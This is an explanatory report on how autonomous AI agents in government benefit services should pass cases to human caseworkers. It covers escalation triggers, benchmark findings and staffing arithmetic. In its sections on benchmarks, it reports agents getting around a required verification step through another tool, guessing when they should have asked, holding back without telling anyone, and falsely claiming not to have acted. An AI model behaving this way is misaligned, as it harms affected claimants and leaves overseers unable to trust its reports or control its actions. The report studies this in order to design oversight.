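# Escalation to Humans in Autonomous Public-Service AI: What Developers and Deployers Should Be Required to Do

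## What escalation means and who is involved

Escalation means passing a case or a planned action from an AI system to a person with the authority to decide it. Customer service and technical support teams have long used the word for referring a query to more senior staff. It matters now in public administration because governments have begun to give AI systems work that officials used to do, such as amending a record or sending a letter that changes what someone is owed. Escalation in these systems requires people to decide which cases still go to a person, build the software that transfers them, and handle them when they arrive.

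### Systems that answer and systems that act

Much of the government AI that the public uses only answers questions. Kannan, writing in *The Indian Express*, gives the example of Kisan e-Mitra, the Indian agriculture ministry's chatbot, which handles more than 8,000 queries a day from farmers about income support, crop insurance and credit. A wrong answer may send a farmer to the wrong office, but it does not change the farmer's file.

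An *AI agent* is a system that pursues a goal over several steps and can act through tools, which are connections to other software that let it, for example, change a record or send a letter. Kannan imagines e-Mitra with such tools, so that it could open a farmer's records, then prepare, submit and track an application. Each step would need an authority that the chatbot never needed, since opening the records means handling personal data and submitting the application is an administrative act. Mistakes would also have wider effects, because one error could affect many files.

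Amy Gleason, who heads the US DOGE Service, a federal technology team, put the same distinction to agencies in November 2026. MeriTalk reported that she asked whether a chatbot is there to answer questions about refunds or to get a valid refund processed. She had tried an agent on her own tax refund from the District of Columbia. It found that the city was waiting for a utility bill, uploaded the bill and followed up with the city by phone. Agents that work for the public body, rather than for the taxpayer as hers did, raise harder questions about escalation because they can change what the body does to people who never chose to use them.

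### A benefits agency and its protocol

A hypothetical benefits agency pays income support and requires claimants to report changes in their circumstances, such as a new job, a new address, or a partner moving in or out. It receives 100,000 of these reports a month, and an AI agent handles them. The agent compares each report with the case file and other records the agency is allowed to consult, then leaves the payment unchanged, adjusts it or suspends it. The agency bought the agent from a software company, which built it on another firm's language model (an AI system that reads and produces text). The agency still employs caseworkers, but far too few to read every report.

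An agent can easily process a claimant's change of address within the same town. A harder case is a claimant who reports that her partner has moved out while the housing record still lists him at her address. If the agent acts on her report, the agency may overpay her for months, but if the agent suspends the payment until the records agree, she may miss her rent. A caseworker can phone her and ask about the discrepancy.

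Whether a caseworker ever gets to do so depends on the agency's *escalation protocol*, the written and technical rules that set what goes to a person, to which person, how fast, and what the agent does in the meantime. That last item is easy to leave out, but it can matter most to the claimant. If the agent suspends her payment before escalating, she goes without the money for as long as the case sits in the queue.

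A *trigger* is a condition that causes an escalation. It can be a type of action (such as any suspension), a low confidence score (an estimate of how likely the system's conclusion is to be right) or the claimant's request to speak to someone. Kannan recommends that agents defer to an official when a decision involves discretion, conflicting information or a significant effect on someone's rights or entitlements. The case of the partner who may have left meets at least two of those conditions.

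Some triggers work through an *approval gate*, a point at which the agent must wait for a person's consent before it acts. The *handoff* is the transfer of the case, including its history, to whoever takes over. A caseworker who receives only a name and a request to review it has to start over. A *missed escalation* is a case that should have gone to a person under the protocol but did not. Missed escalations are hard to find because no caseworker looked at them. A case that reaches a caseworker can still get no real decision because of *automation bias*, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

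A *configurable control* is a setting that the developer supplies and the agency uses to decide when and how people take part. A *fixed minimum* is a trigger or control that the agency cannot switch off.

### Blanket approval, appeals and emergency stops

Escalation sends some cases to a person and lets most go through, so it differs from having a person approve every action. At three minutes each, reading 100,000 reports a month would take 5,000 hours, which is roughly the work that the agency bought the agent to avoid. Real services already run into this limit. Cognizant (2026), an IT services company, relays a report from Baiyun district in Guangzhou, China, where ten staff once sorted more than 3,000 complaint work orders a day and one person now oversees their dispatch. If that person tried to check every order in an eight-hour day, each would get less than ten seconds. A protocol can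 still require approval for one kind of action, such as suspensions.

An appeal comes after the decision, and the claimant has to know that something went wrong, know that she can challenge it, and then do so, perhaps while her payment is stopped. Escalation happens before the action takes effect and can happen without any effort from her. Even a good appeals process therefore cannot replace an escalation protocol, because it does not help people who do not complain. Claimants still need a way to appeal after escalation, because the caseworker who receives the case can get it wrong.

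In an emergency stop, the agency halts the agent altogether, whereas escalation takes one case away from the agent and leaves it running. McMullen, in *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test*, argues for something close to an emergency stop, in which an operator can revoke an agent's authority in one place and every connected system then refuses it at once. (She runs AmanTrue, a company that builds control infrastructure for agents.) Such a stop is the right response to an agent that is corrupting files, but it doesn't decide any cases. The month's reports are still there the next morning, and the claimant whose partner moved out is waiting along with everyone else.

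### What governments had running in 2026

In three countries' government programmes, the plans for AI agents that take actions are mostly well ahead of what the systems now do, which leaves some time to write the rules.

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the federal government intends to move half of its sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making". Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister, described models that can run a series of actions without human intervention. He also said the government would assess ministers and directors general partly on how fast they make the change. The April 2026 framework provides for a phased rollout with continuous assessment, but the announcement contains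 no rule on when a case must reach an official. Without one, ministers and directors general assessed on speed may have a reason to limit escalation, since it slows cases down.

The first four Emirati agents are much more modest than the target. In the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*, one agent supports procurement teams, one helps with tax data verification and review, a "customer happiness" agent finds information for service staff, and a technical support agent manages IT services. As the government describes them, none decides a resident's case. The Dubai Media Office also reported that the Cabinet has since approved a training programme for 80,000 federal employees and a first list of services to move to AI agents, which includes services for citizens and residents.

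McMullen also describes a "control tower" in the Emirati system. Every federal agent must connect to it, and it logs each agent's actions and reasoning for audit by people and by AI. Such a log can help an auditor find missed escalations afterwards, but the protocol determines whether a suspension waits for a caseworker.

South Korea's AI Government24 is an assistant for finding public services. Cognizant, relaying the ministry's figures, reports that it had 30 million query conversations between 9 March and 20 June 2026, and that 54.9% of users picked a service it recommended and went on to the application process. That percentage does not measure how many of those people picked the wrong service, or needed an official and did not find one. In one case, a 70-year-old who lived alone asked, with a spelling mistake, what benefits the government provides, and applied on the spot through a button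 beside the answer. In the pilot, the assistant recommended services and the person applied. From December 2026, the ministry plans a trial in which the assistant issues key documents inside the conversation, without an application form.

A separate Korean pilot already takes small actions on the state's behalf. *Ministry of the Interior and Safety Launches Pilot Service* (Asia Business Daily, 2026) reports that users of the Naver or KakaoTalk app can request a certificate and receive it after authenticating once, and can also book public sports facilities and meeting rooms. A wrong booking is a nuisance, but it is far less serious than wrongly suspending a benefit, which can cause someone to lose their tenancy.

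America.gov, the US government's new entry point to federal services, opened on 29 September 2026. At launch it answered questions and directed people to the right service, and the government planned to let users complete processes on the platform in 2027, according to FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together*. ExecutiveGov's *Trump Launches America.gov Federal Services Portal* (2026) reported that two of these processes, passport renewal and Medicare enrolment, were expected sooner, later in 2026. On 5 November, Gleason still described sign-in and performing work for users as future steps. Agencies must eventually connect all public-facing online services that reach more than 100,000 users in any twelve months, except tax filing and sensitive national security services.

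The site also shows what a question-answering system does when it reaches a limit. Scribner (2026), in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*, tried one of the site's suggested questions, about investing in a child's future. The chatbot replied that it could not give investment, tax or legal advice, then listed some common methods. This refusal is not an escalation because no person takes over the question. That may be tolerable for general information, but an agent partway through a Medicare enrolment cannot simply decline and leave the application unfinished.

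The US Department of Veterans Affairs is closer to the invented benefits agency. Its automated tools gather medical records and organise the evidence for disability claims. According to Cognizant, the department states that AI makes no denial decisions and that human raters decide. This sets a firm limit for one type of outcome but doesn't specify which of the other steps a person should check.

### From the model to the claimant

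Each of these systems involves a chain of organisations. The *model developer* trains the underlying model. The *system developer* builds the agent on that model by writing its instructions, connecting its tools, and including or omitting the means of escalation. "Developer" alone covers both. The *deployer*, here usually a public body, uses the system under its own authority, and its caseworkers take the cases that the agent passes on. The affected person, whose payment or passport is at stake, has no contract with any of the companies.

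America.gov shows most of these links. Google and xAI supply the models, Gemini and Grok. The National Design Studio, a White House team, built the site, and the General Services Administration operates it. The agencies behind it keep their own records, systems and statutory responsibilities, according to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026). The deployer's role is therefore split. Once passport renewals run through the site, a doubtful application would begin in a chat that the General Services Administration operates, but a State Department official would need to decide it. An escalation protocol that covered only the General Services Administration would not get the case to that official. The terms between the government and the model companies are not public. FedScoop asked the White House about the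 contracts and got no immediate answer.

One organisation can also hold several roles. Kakao (2026) built its part of the Korean certificate pilot on its own model, Kanana, so it is both model developer and system developer, with the ministry as its partner. A public body can be both developer and deployer. Seocho District in Seoul appears to be both, since Asia Business Daily's *Seocho District Develops and Launches Agent-Type AI Chatbot "Seocho AIgent"* reports that the district developed and launched an agent that handles reservations and applications. Such a body cannot blame a supplier when a control is missing. Under the EU AI Act, a body that has a contractor develop a system and puts it into service under its own name can also count as the "provider", the Act's word for the party with the developer's duties.

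### Who chooses, who builds and who staffs

Suppose the benefits agency wants a caseworker to see every suspension before it takes effect. The plan can fail because the agency has no power to set that rule, or because the software has no such setting. Even with both in place, it can fail if cases pile up over a long holiday in an inbox that nobody reads. What the law should require of developers and deployers therefore depends on who can set the rule, who can build the setting, and who can make sure someone reads the cases, and these may be different parties.

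One view is that the deployer should choose the triggers because it has legal authority over the decision. Another is that the developer should choose them because it knows most about where its system fails. On a mixed view, legislation would set a fixed minimum and deployers could add to it.

The law could require developers to supply configurable escalation controls with any agent they sell to a public body. Or it could leave the matter to procurement, so that each agency gets the controls it asks and pays for, or builds its own.

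The deployer's own caseworkers usually receive escalations. A contractor's staff can do this instead, but they receive an escalation in the full sense only if they have the authority to decide the case.

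## Deciding which cases must go to a person

A benefits agency's escalation protocol can send a case to a caseworker based on six kinds of trigger: the action the agent is about to take, the agent's uncertainty, differences from the cases the agency tested, conflicting evidence, signs that someone is in distress or danger, and a claimant's request for a person. Ordinary software can detect some of these, but others depend on the language model detecting something about the case or its own work. Recent experiments suggest that models often fail to do this.

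### Actions that must wait for consent

To write a trigger for an action, the agency needs a list of everything the agent can do through its tools. For each action, the agency has to know whether it can undo the action, whether the action leaves someone worse off, and whether the action changes anyone's legal position. The agency's lawyers and caseworkers can answer these questions without knowing how the model works.

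Detection is also simple, because the agent has to send a request to the payment system to suspend a payment, and that system can refuse the request unless a caseworker has approved it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) describes two ways to build such limits without relying on the model to follow its instructions. *Tool fencing* puts the limit in the tool itself, which rejects forbidden requests. *Write staging* has the agent write a draft that takes effect only when someone commits it.

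Models do attempt actions they should not. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents simulated tasks in which they should have held back. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made $500 transfers after acknowledging that the tool for verifying the transfers was missing. Three models tried to send $5 million and failed only because the balance in the simulated account was too low.

An action trigger fails when its list of actions is wrong. Safin and Balta count emailing a document to another office as reversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, gives emailing a customer as its example of an irreversible action. Both can be right, because an official can forward a misdirected document, but the agency cannot unsend a letter telling a claimant that her payment has stopped.

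The list can also omit another way to get the same result. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed a required verification step by using a different tool. A benefits agent that isn't allowed to suspend a payment but is allowed to set it to zero could bypass the restriction in the same way.

"Adverse" is also hard to define. Raising a claimant's payment can harm her, because she will owe the money back if the report behind the increase was wrong. And a trigger tied to actions can't catch a failure to act. If a claimant reports that she has lost her job and the agent wrongly leaves her payment unchanged, it sends no request that the payment system could refuse.

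Requiring a person to approve irreversible actions need not hold up much work. In a sample of nearly a million tool requests, Anthropic found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. Almost half of the requests came from software engineering, though, so a benefits agency would have to measure the rate in its own work.

### Low confidence

Most of the adjustments that a benefits agent makes will be correct, but the agency cannot know in advance which ones will be wrong. A confidence trigger is meant to catch these errors by escalating any case whose confidence score falls below a threshold. The choice of threshold depends partly on how many caseworkers are available, which the next section covers, but the agency also has to know how often the system is right at each score. The score is *calibrated* if the system is right in about nine out of ten cases that it scores at 0.9, and similarly at other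 levels.

A rule that escalates cases when the model's confidence is low cannot be enforced from outside the way an action trigger can. The payment system can detect a request to suspend a payment, but it cannot detect that the model has misread the case. It can only check a confidence score from the model or another part of the same system. If an agent is right on 70% of reports from self-employed claimants but scores all of them at 0.95, a threshold of 0.9 will not stop any of those reports, even if the gate works perfectly.

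*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) models this dependence mathematically. The agent in its model starts with an estimate of the probability that it will succeed and updates the estimate as it works. It hands over to a stronger model, rather than to a person, once the expected value of doing so exceeds that of carrying on. The paper derives a bound on how much the agent loses by deciding this way, and the bound depends on how well calibrated the estimate is. In simulations, poor calibration made the method fail. The paper does not settle whether the signals from current language models are good enough.

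Safin and Balta report that an unnamed public body replaced an approval gate with a confidence trigger. The organisation receives a steady stream of PDFs, emails and receipts. Its system identifies the unit responsible for each item, writes a summary and emails the item to that unit. In an earlier configuration, a specialist reviewed every classification before the item went out. As the classifier became more accurate, the designers expected so few misdirected items that they left this step out of the production version. The system now sends items with a low confidence score to a specialist and dispatches the rest automatically.

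Safin and Balta's reasons concern the nature of the work as well as the accuracy. Sorting documents is repetitive, high-volume work with clear criteria for success. An official receives every item and can notice if one has been misrouted. The system also writes a justification for each classification, so auditors can check the items that no specialist saw. Safin and Balta add that write staging would have been warranted if the system had written directly to an authoritative case record.

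They give no error rate or threshold, so it is hard to judge how good the trade-off was. This system still looks like a better candidate than the benefits agent. Its score comes from a conventional classifier, a program that sorts items into fixed categories, and the organisation can compare past scores with the specialists' answers. The official at the other end can also correct a mistake, whereas a claimant whose payment the agent has wrongly cut will notice but cannot restore it herself.

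### Tests of whether agents ask for help

An agent can also escalate on its own judgement, without a score, by asking a question or declining to continue. According to MeriTalk, Amy Gleason of the US DOGE Service thinks agencies' performance measures should cover whether a service recognises when to escalate to a human. Experiments published in 2026 give some idea of what agencies would find.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and put three to five gaps in each by removing information, making it ambiguous or contradicting it. The agent could ask about a gap through a tool that stood in for a knowledgeable colleague. When the researchers supplied all the information, four leading models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When the models had to decide whether to ask, they solved 5% to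 39%. On the programming tasks, they solved 67% to 85% with all the information supplied, but less than 10% when they had to decide whether to ask.

GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps in the database tasks and mostly made confident guesses instead. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, asking about 61%, but it often recognised in its written reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. When the researchers gave Claude the written task without access to the database, it asked about only 11%. Many gaps became apparent only after the agent started working through the files, so a benefits agency that screened reports only on arrival would probably miss many of the cases that need a person.

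The benchmark measures how models behave on the cases for which escalation exists, so these percentages do not predict the error rate on an ordinary caseload. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never passed without asking questions, while most reports to a benefits agency are complete. They also showed that model developers can improve this behaviour through training. A smaller model, rewarded for useful questions and penalised for irrelevant ones, learned to ask better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks, and vice versa.

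Liu and colleagues also tested for excessive caution. They built 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair the agent should act, and in the other a single change makes acting wrong. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and the average was 45.7%. The models were no more careful when a task would change records than when it only asked for a report.

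In 17.8% of the runs in which the agent should have held back, it held back without telling anyone. Liu and colleagues treat this as a failure. In a benefits agency it would be a serious one, because the claimant's report would sit unprocessed and no caseworker would know. In another 2.6% of runs, the agent took the action and then claimed it had not.

Developers have released newer models since these tests, but a more capable model is not necessarily better at this. Liu and colleagues found that successive Claude and Gemini models became better at holding back, while successive GPT-5 models became better at acting and worse at holding back. An agency whose supplier changes the underlying model therefore can't assume that the agent will still escalate the same cases.

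Anthropic's study covers 500,000 real sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches, while 11% of stops were to get approval before an action. Anthropic thinks this suggests that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments. The data also come from a single product, used overwhelmingly for programming, and Claude did the classifying.

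Anthropic's finding is compatible with the poor benchmark results, because an agent could ask more questions as the work gets harder and still miss most of the gaps that matter. This evidence suggests that an agent's own judgement is useful as an additional trigger for escalation, but too unreliable to be the only one when a mistake can make someone lose their income.

### Cases outside the tested range

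The agency can write this trigger only if it has a record of what it tested, such as the types of report, languages and kinds of household. Software can then compare each new case with that record if the relevant facts are in the case file, but it cannot easily do so when the unusual part is in a claimant's own words. Agents are fairly good at recognising that they lack a tool for the job, which was the easiest category in Liu and colleagues' tests at 67%, but a case can also be new to an agent that has every tool it needs.

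AI systems usually fail here by treating an unusual case as a familiar one. In April 2025 the US Social Security Administration put an AI chatbot on its national telephone line. The chatbot answers 74 frequently asked questions, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025). John McGing, a former employee of the agency, called on his son's behalf to ask how to prevent overpayments that the government might later claw back. He told KFF Health News, for *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*, that the bot kept giving canned answers to generic questions. AARP's *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service* describes a legal-aid client who asked whether the agency had processed a request to reconsider an overpayment. The bot replied with information about a railroad retirement programme and domestic partnerships.

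No agency can test everything before launch. Brian Peltier, the Social Security Administration's chief AI officer, argues that AI agents are ready for government work but can behave in unexpected ways. In MeriTalk's *SSA AI Chief*, he advises agencies to keep testing and to sample what the system does in live use. Those samples should also show which kinds of cases the tests left out.

### Conflicting evidence

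The agency has to decide which records count, whether one overrides the others, and how large a difference matters before it can write a trigger for conflicting evidence. Without a threshold for differences, a misspelt street name will send a case to a caseworker just as conflicting evidence about whether a partner has moved out will. Ordinary software can compare facts in fixed fields, such as an address or a monthly wage, but the model has to find a conflict between a letter and a caseworker's note.

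Of the eight categories in Liu and colleagues' tests, models did worst on conflicting evidence, averaging 28%. Among failures in which the problem emerged during the work, 74% came after a tool had already returned the information that revealed it. Seven models also acted too early, cancelling a flight before flagging that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. A benefits agent would make the same mistake if it suspended a payment before comparing the records, so the protocol should require the comparison first.

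Automatic checks on text are not yet a dependable substitute. In *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, Ozturk and Aydiner (2026) tested two checks meant to distinguish sources that contradict a claim from sources that are silent on it. Both scored 0.008, against a required minimum of 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The experiment was internal, and the authors are affiliated with the system's developer, but they had little reason to exaggerate a failure.

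### Distress and danger

The agency has to define what counts as a sign of danger, such as talk of self-harm, violence at home, or having no money for food. It also has to specify who takes these cases and how quickly, since a person in danger should not wait in the ordinary queue. Some laws on crisis referral set part of this, as a later section describes. Usually the model itself, or a separate classifier that reads each message, detects these signs.

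A trigger based on a list of alarming phrases will miss people who do not describe their trouble in the expected words. Kristen Dama, a managing attorney at Community Legal Services of Philadelphia, told AARP that many of her clients have mental health or cognitive problems and need a trained person to help them explain what they need. A system might identify such people by signs of difficulty with the process itself, such as asking the same question three times or repeatedly hanging up and calling back.

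The trigger will also fire on figures of speech. Each false alarm wastes a few minutes of a caseworker's time, but a missed emergency can do far more harm, so the agency should accept a fair number of false alarms. Neither HiL-Bench nor AgentAbstain has a category for a person in distress, so their results provide little evidence of how well agents would notice one.

### The person's own request

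A request for a person is the simplest trigger to write. The agency has to decide which words and key presses count as a request and know when staff are on duty, but neither the agency nor the AI agent has to judge the merits of the case. Even this trigger can fail, as it has on the Social Security Administration's telephone line.

AARP says callers can try to bypass the bot by saying "agent". McGing found that pressing keys did nothing, and he reached an employee only after the bot, in his words, "glitched or whatever". In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2025), four senators cited an audio clip of a caller who repeatedly asked for a live agent and did not get one. They had also received reports of the bot hanging up before answering callers' questions. Former officials told KFF Health News that the agency had tested a similar bot under President Biden and judged it not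 ready.

The agency calls the bot a big success and told AARP that automation frees staff for more complex needs. Dama said the bot had improved dramatically since its launch, despite her clients' complaints. The inspector general found that telephone service overall improved in the 2025 fiscal year, when employees and automation together served 68 million callers, 65% more than the year before.

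Neither the complaints nor the agency's own figures show how common the problem was. Automation handled almost 2.9 million calls a month, up from about 300,000 a year earlier, but that count doesn't show how many of the callers had wanted a person. The agency offers its post-call survey only to callers who speak to an employee. People who asked for a person and never got one could complain on the website, but they were not among the survey's respondents, 87% of whom said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact.

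Callers whom the bot passed on to an employee could still fail to reach one. Employees answer on weekdays from 8 am to 7 pm, and callers facing a wait of more than five minutes can ask for a callback. The inspector general found that the agency cancelled any callbacks it had not made by the end of the day. Around 25 million calls that year ended without service because callers hung up, callbacks failed or all the lines were busy. The inspector general does not attribute these failures to the bot.

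By June 2026 the agency was reporting much shorter waits. Commissioner Frank Bisignano said in the Associated Press's *After long waits at the Social Security Administration* (2026) that callers can use the technology or talk to somebody. Federal News Network's *Social Security chief touts customer service metrics* (2026) reported that the agency had moved over 2,000 employees from claims work and field offices to the phones. The extra phone staff may well help callers who get past the bot, but they do nothing for a caller whose request the bot fails to recognise.

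As far as possible, the model should not decide whether someone who asks for a person reaches one. A telephone system can connect anyone who presses zero to a person without involving the model, and a website can show a button that does the same. The system should also log each request and its outcome so that the agency can count failed requests.

### Five triggers for the benefits agency

The benefits agency could begin with a rule that the payment continues at its current rate while a case waits, unless a caseworker decides otherwise.

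1. The agent may not suspend, reduce or end a payment, or demand repayment, until a caseworker has approved that action. The payment system refuses any such request without an approval, and treats a payment of zero as a suspension.
2. If a report conflicts with a record that the agency may consult, on who lives in the household, where they live or what they earn, the case goes to a caseworker before the agent changes anything. Software compares the fixed fields, and the agent flags conflicts that it finds in letters and notes.
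3. A report goes to a caseworker if its type, its language or the claimant's kind of household is missing from the record of tested cases, or if its confidence score is below the agency's threshold. The agent may also escalate any other case that it cannot resolve.
4. If a message suggests that someone is in danger, or that the claimant cannot manage the process, the agent stops and connects her with a trained member of staff.
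5. If the claimant asks for a person, in any words or by pressing a key or button, the system transfers her without asking why. If nobody is on duty, it books a callback that stays open until someone has spoken to her.

A change of address within the same town will normally trigger none of these rules. The case of the claimant whose partner has moved out triggers the second, because the housing record still lists him at her address. The first rule alone would not have sent her case to a person, since acting on her report would raise her payment. The software can apply the second rule even if the agent is entirely confident in her report, because both addresses are in fixed fields.

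## Setting thresholds and staffing the queue

The benefits agency's protocol escalates any case whose confidence score falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold sends more cases to caseworkers, so the agency has to employ more of them, while lowering it lets more of the agent's mistakes reach claimants. Research on when a machine should pass a decision to a person offers a simple rule for choosing the threshold, but the rule requires a figure for the harm a wrong decision does, which engineers cannot supply.

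### Selective prediction and learning to defer

In *selective prediction*, a system answers only when its estimated chance of being correct is high enough, and otherwise declines. Chow introduced the idea in 1957, in work on machines that recognise printed characters. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) summarises the approach that grew out of his work, which sets a constant penalty for declining as a fraction of the penalty for a mistake. If the penalty for declining is a tenth of the penalty for a mistake, the system should answer only when its estimated chance of being correct is at least 90%.

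The cost of declining to answer a case is often unknown, and El-Yaniv and Wiener thought cost models unsuitable for this reason, according to *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019). They studied the trade-off between the error rate and *coverage*, the share of cases the system answers itself. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) explains that a user can set a maximum error rate and maximize coverage, or set the coverage and minimize errors.

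Geifman and El-Yaniv took the first approach in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They tested their method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the system's top five guesses. The method could guarantee with 99.9% probability an error rate of 2% while the system answered almost 60% of the test cases. In *SelectiveNet* (2019), they had the user choose the coverage instead.

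The benefits agency has the same choice. It can cap the error rate among the agent's unreviewed decisions at 0.5% and hire as many caseworkers as that requires, or it can budget for a fixed number of caseworkers and accept the resulting error rate. It cannot choose both figures freely without a better agent.

Selective prediction does not account for who handles the cases the machine declines. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed *learning to defer*, in which the system also learns where the person is strong or weak. In their example, a model is poor at detecting one kind of melanoma. If the doctor is even worse, the model should probably make the prediction despite its uncertainty. They proved that selective prediction is the special case of learning to defer in which the person does equally well on every case.

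One experiment used records of criminal defendants to predict reoffending. The reviewer was a second program with extra information, and the researchers made it unreliable by randomly reversing 30% of its decisions about younger defendants. The system learned to send it fewer of those cases. The best combinations of system and reviewer were more accurate than either alone, even though this reviewer was less accurate overall than the system. The experiment shows that the method can adapt to a reviewer's weaknesses, but it did not test what happens when human reviewers get tired or start trusting the machine too much.

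Mozannar and Sontag proved that a system makes the fewest mistakes if it defers to a person whenever that person is at least as likely as the system to be right. They also showed how to add a penalty for each review.

### A rule for a single case

These ideas give a rule an agency can calculate by hand. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's decision is wrong, *H* the harm if a wrong decision takes effect, *r* the probability that a reviewer corrects a wrong decision, and *c* the cost of a review.

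If the agent acts alone, the expected harm is p × H. If the case goes to a reviewer, some wrong decisions still get through, so the expected harm is p × (1 − r) × H, and the agency also pays c. Escalation is better when the second total is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

**p × r × H > c**

Suppose a wrong decision does $500 of harm, a review costs $10, and reviewers correct 70% of wrong decisions. The agency should then escalate any case with more than a 2.9% chance of being wrong, because 10 ÷ (0.7 × 500) is about 0.029. If the system's confidence scores are well calibrated, those are the cases scoring below about 0.97. If reviewers corrected every error, the threshold would be 2%. Less reliable reviewers justify fewer escalations because each review prevents less harm.

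### What the rule leaves out

Reviewers also change correct decisions into wrong ones. If they do this in 1% of the cases that the agent got right, and each of these errors also does $500 of harm, the threshold rises from 2.9% to 4.2%. An agency that measures only how many errors its caseworkers fix will overestimate the value of review.

The harm also varies from case to case. An overpayment of $40 is a minor problem for most claimants, but a wrongly suspended payment can lead to eviction. If a wrongful suspension does $5,000 of harm, then by the same calculation the agent should escalate any suspension with more than a 0.29% chance of being wrong. To act alone, it would have to be right more than 997 times in 1,000, and few agencies could show that theirs is that accurate. This supports the protocol's rule that a caseworker approves every suspension, whatever the confidence score.

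Some harms to claimants, such as losing a home or being treated as a fraudster for weeks, have no sensible price. An agency can put a figure on them for planning, but the calculation will then look more precise than it is. A fixed trigger avoids this problem by sending the case to a person without any estimate of harm.

The $10 covers the caseworker's time but not the claimant's wait. Someone who has just lost her job and is due a higher payment loses money every week her case sits in a queue, even if the agent's decision was right. The rule also treats each case separately, as though a caseworker were always free to take it.

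### Staffing the benefits agency

In this invented example, the agent would get 2,000 of the month's 100,000 reports wrong if it acted alone. The agency ranks the reports by risk and considers escalating the riskiest 5% or 20%. Each review takes 15 minutes, which allows for a phone call, and each caseworker has 120 hours a month for reviews.

| | Riskiest 5% | Riskiest 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Cases escalated | 5,000 | 20,000 |
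| Wrong decisions among them | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| Hours of review | 1,250 | 5,000 |
| Caseworkers needed | 11 | 42 |
| Errors left if reviewers correct 70% | 1,160 | 740 |
| Errors left if reviewers correct all of them | 800 | 200 |

The first 11 caseworkers catch far more wrong decisions per person than the next 31, because almost a quarter of decisions are wrong in the riskiest 5% of reports, compared with 4% in the next 15%. The 4% rate is still above the 2.9% threshold, so on these figures the agency should escalate the riskiest 20%, or close to it. Escalating more would be poor value, since only 0.25% of the remaining decisions are wrong and a $10 review would prevent less than $1 of harm on average.

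Properly reviewing the riskiest 20% of reports takes as many hours as the three-minute check of every report that the agency wanted to avoid. The agency would need even more staff for cases outside that 20% that reach a caseworker through other triggers, such as requests for a person.

The quality of review matters about as much as the number of reviewers. If 11 caseworkers corrected every error in the cases they reviewed, 800 errors would remain, close to the 740 left by 42 caseworkers who correct 70%. Better training or fuller case files might therefore achieve nearly as much as hiring 31 more caseworkers, although no agency will get perfect review.

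Escalating more reports may make caseworkers less careful. When the agency escalates 20% of reports, the agent is right in 91% of the cases that caseworkers see, which could encourage them to approve everything. If the share of errors they correct fell from 70% to 46%, the 42 caseworkers would correct 828 errors a month, fewer than the 840 that a more attentive team of 11 would correct.

The agency also has to measure its error rates. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that gets feedback on its accuracy only when an expert reviews a case. If early results lead the system to overestimate its accuracy at some confidence level, it stops sending those cases for review and never gets the evidence that would correct the estimate. The paper's algorithm starts with pessimistic estimates of accuracy, so it sends more cases for review until it has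 enough results.

An agency could also have caseworkers check a random sample of the decisions the agent made alone. Checking 500 a month would take about one caseworker's time. If the agency escalates only the riskiest 5%, the sample would contain about four errors, enough to reveal a sharp rise in the error rate but not a small one.

### When too many cases arrive at once

Monthly averages hide what happens in a bad week. With 20 working days in a month, the agency that escalates 5% of reports sends its 11 caseworkers 250 cases a day. They can clear 264, so they keep up on an ordinary day.

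Suppose a large employer closes and 750 cases arrive each day for five days. The backlog grows by 486 cases a day and reaches 2,430. When arrivals return to normal, the caseworkers can handle 14 extra cases a day, so they need about 174 working days, more than eight months, to clear the backlog. If they take cases in order, someone whose case arrives at the end of the surge waits about nine working days for a review.

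A little spare capacity makes a large difference. With 12 caseworkers instead of 11, the backlog from the same surge would take about 61 working days to clear. If the agency kept 11 but borrowed five trained staff from another office once the surge ended, it would clear the backlog in just over 18 working days. An agency that hires only enough people for an average month is in effect choosing long delays after any surge.

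It could also escalate fewer cases while the queue is long, which is the best policy in the model that Saketos and colleagues analyse. Each new case delays others, so the burden of a review grows with the backlog, and the system should send a case to an expert only if the expected harm from an error is greater than that burden. They found that taking the queue into account was essential when experts were too slow to keep up, both in simulations and on mathematics and medical questions.

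Their model assumes that experts are always right and that all costs are known. When the queue is full, the system has to give its own answer, which at a benefits agency would mean letting the agent decide because nobody was free to check. If the agency left the 2,430 surplus cases to the agent, and those cases were as error-prone as its usual escalations, about 583 claimants would get a wrong decision. Reviewers would have corrected around 408 of those decisions.

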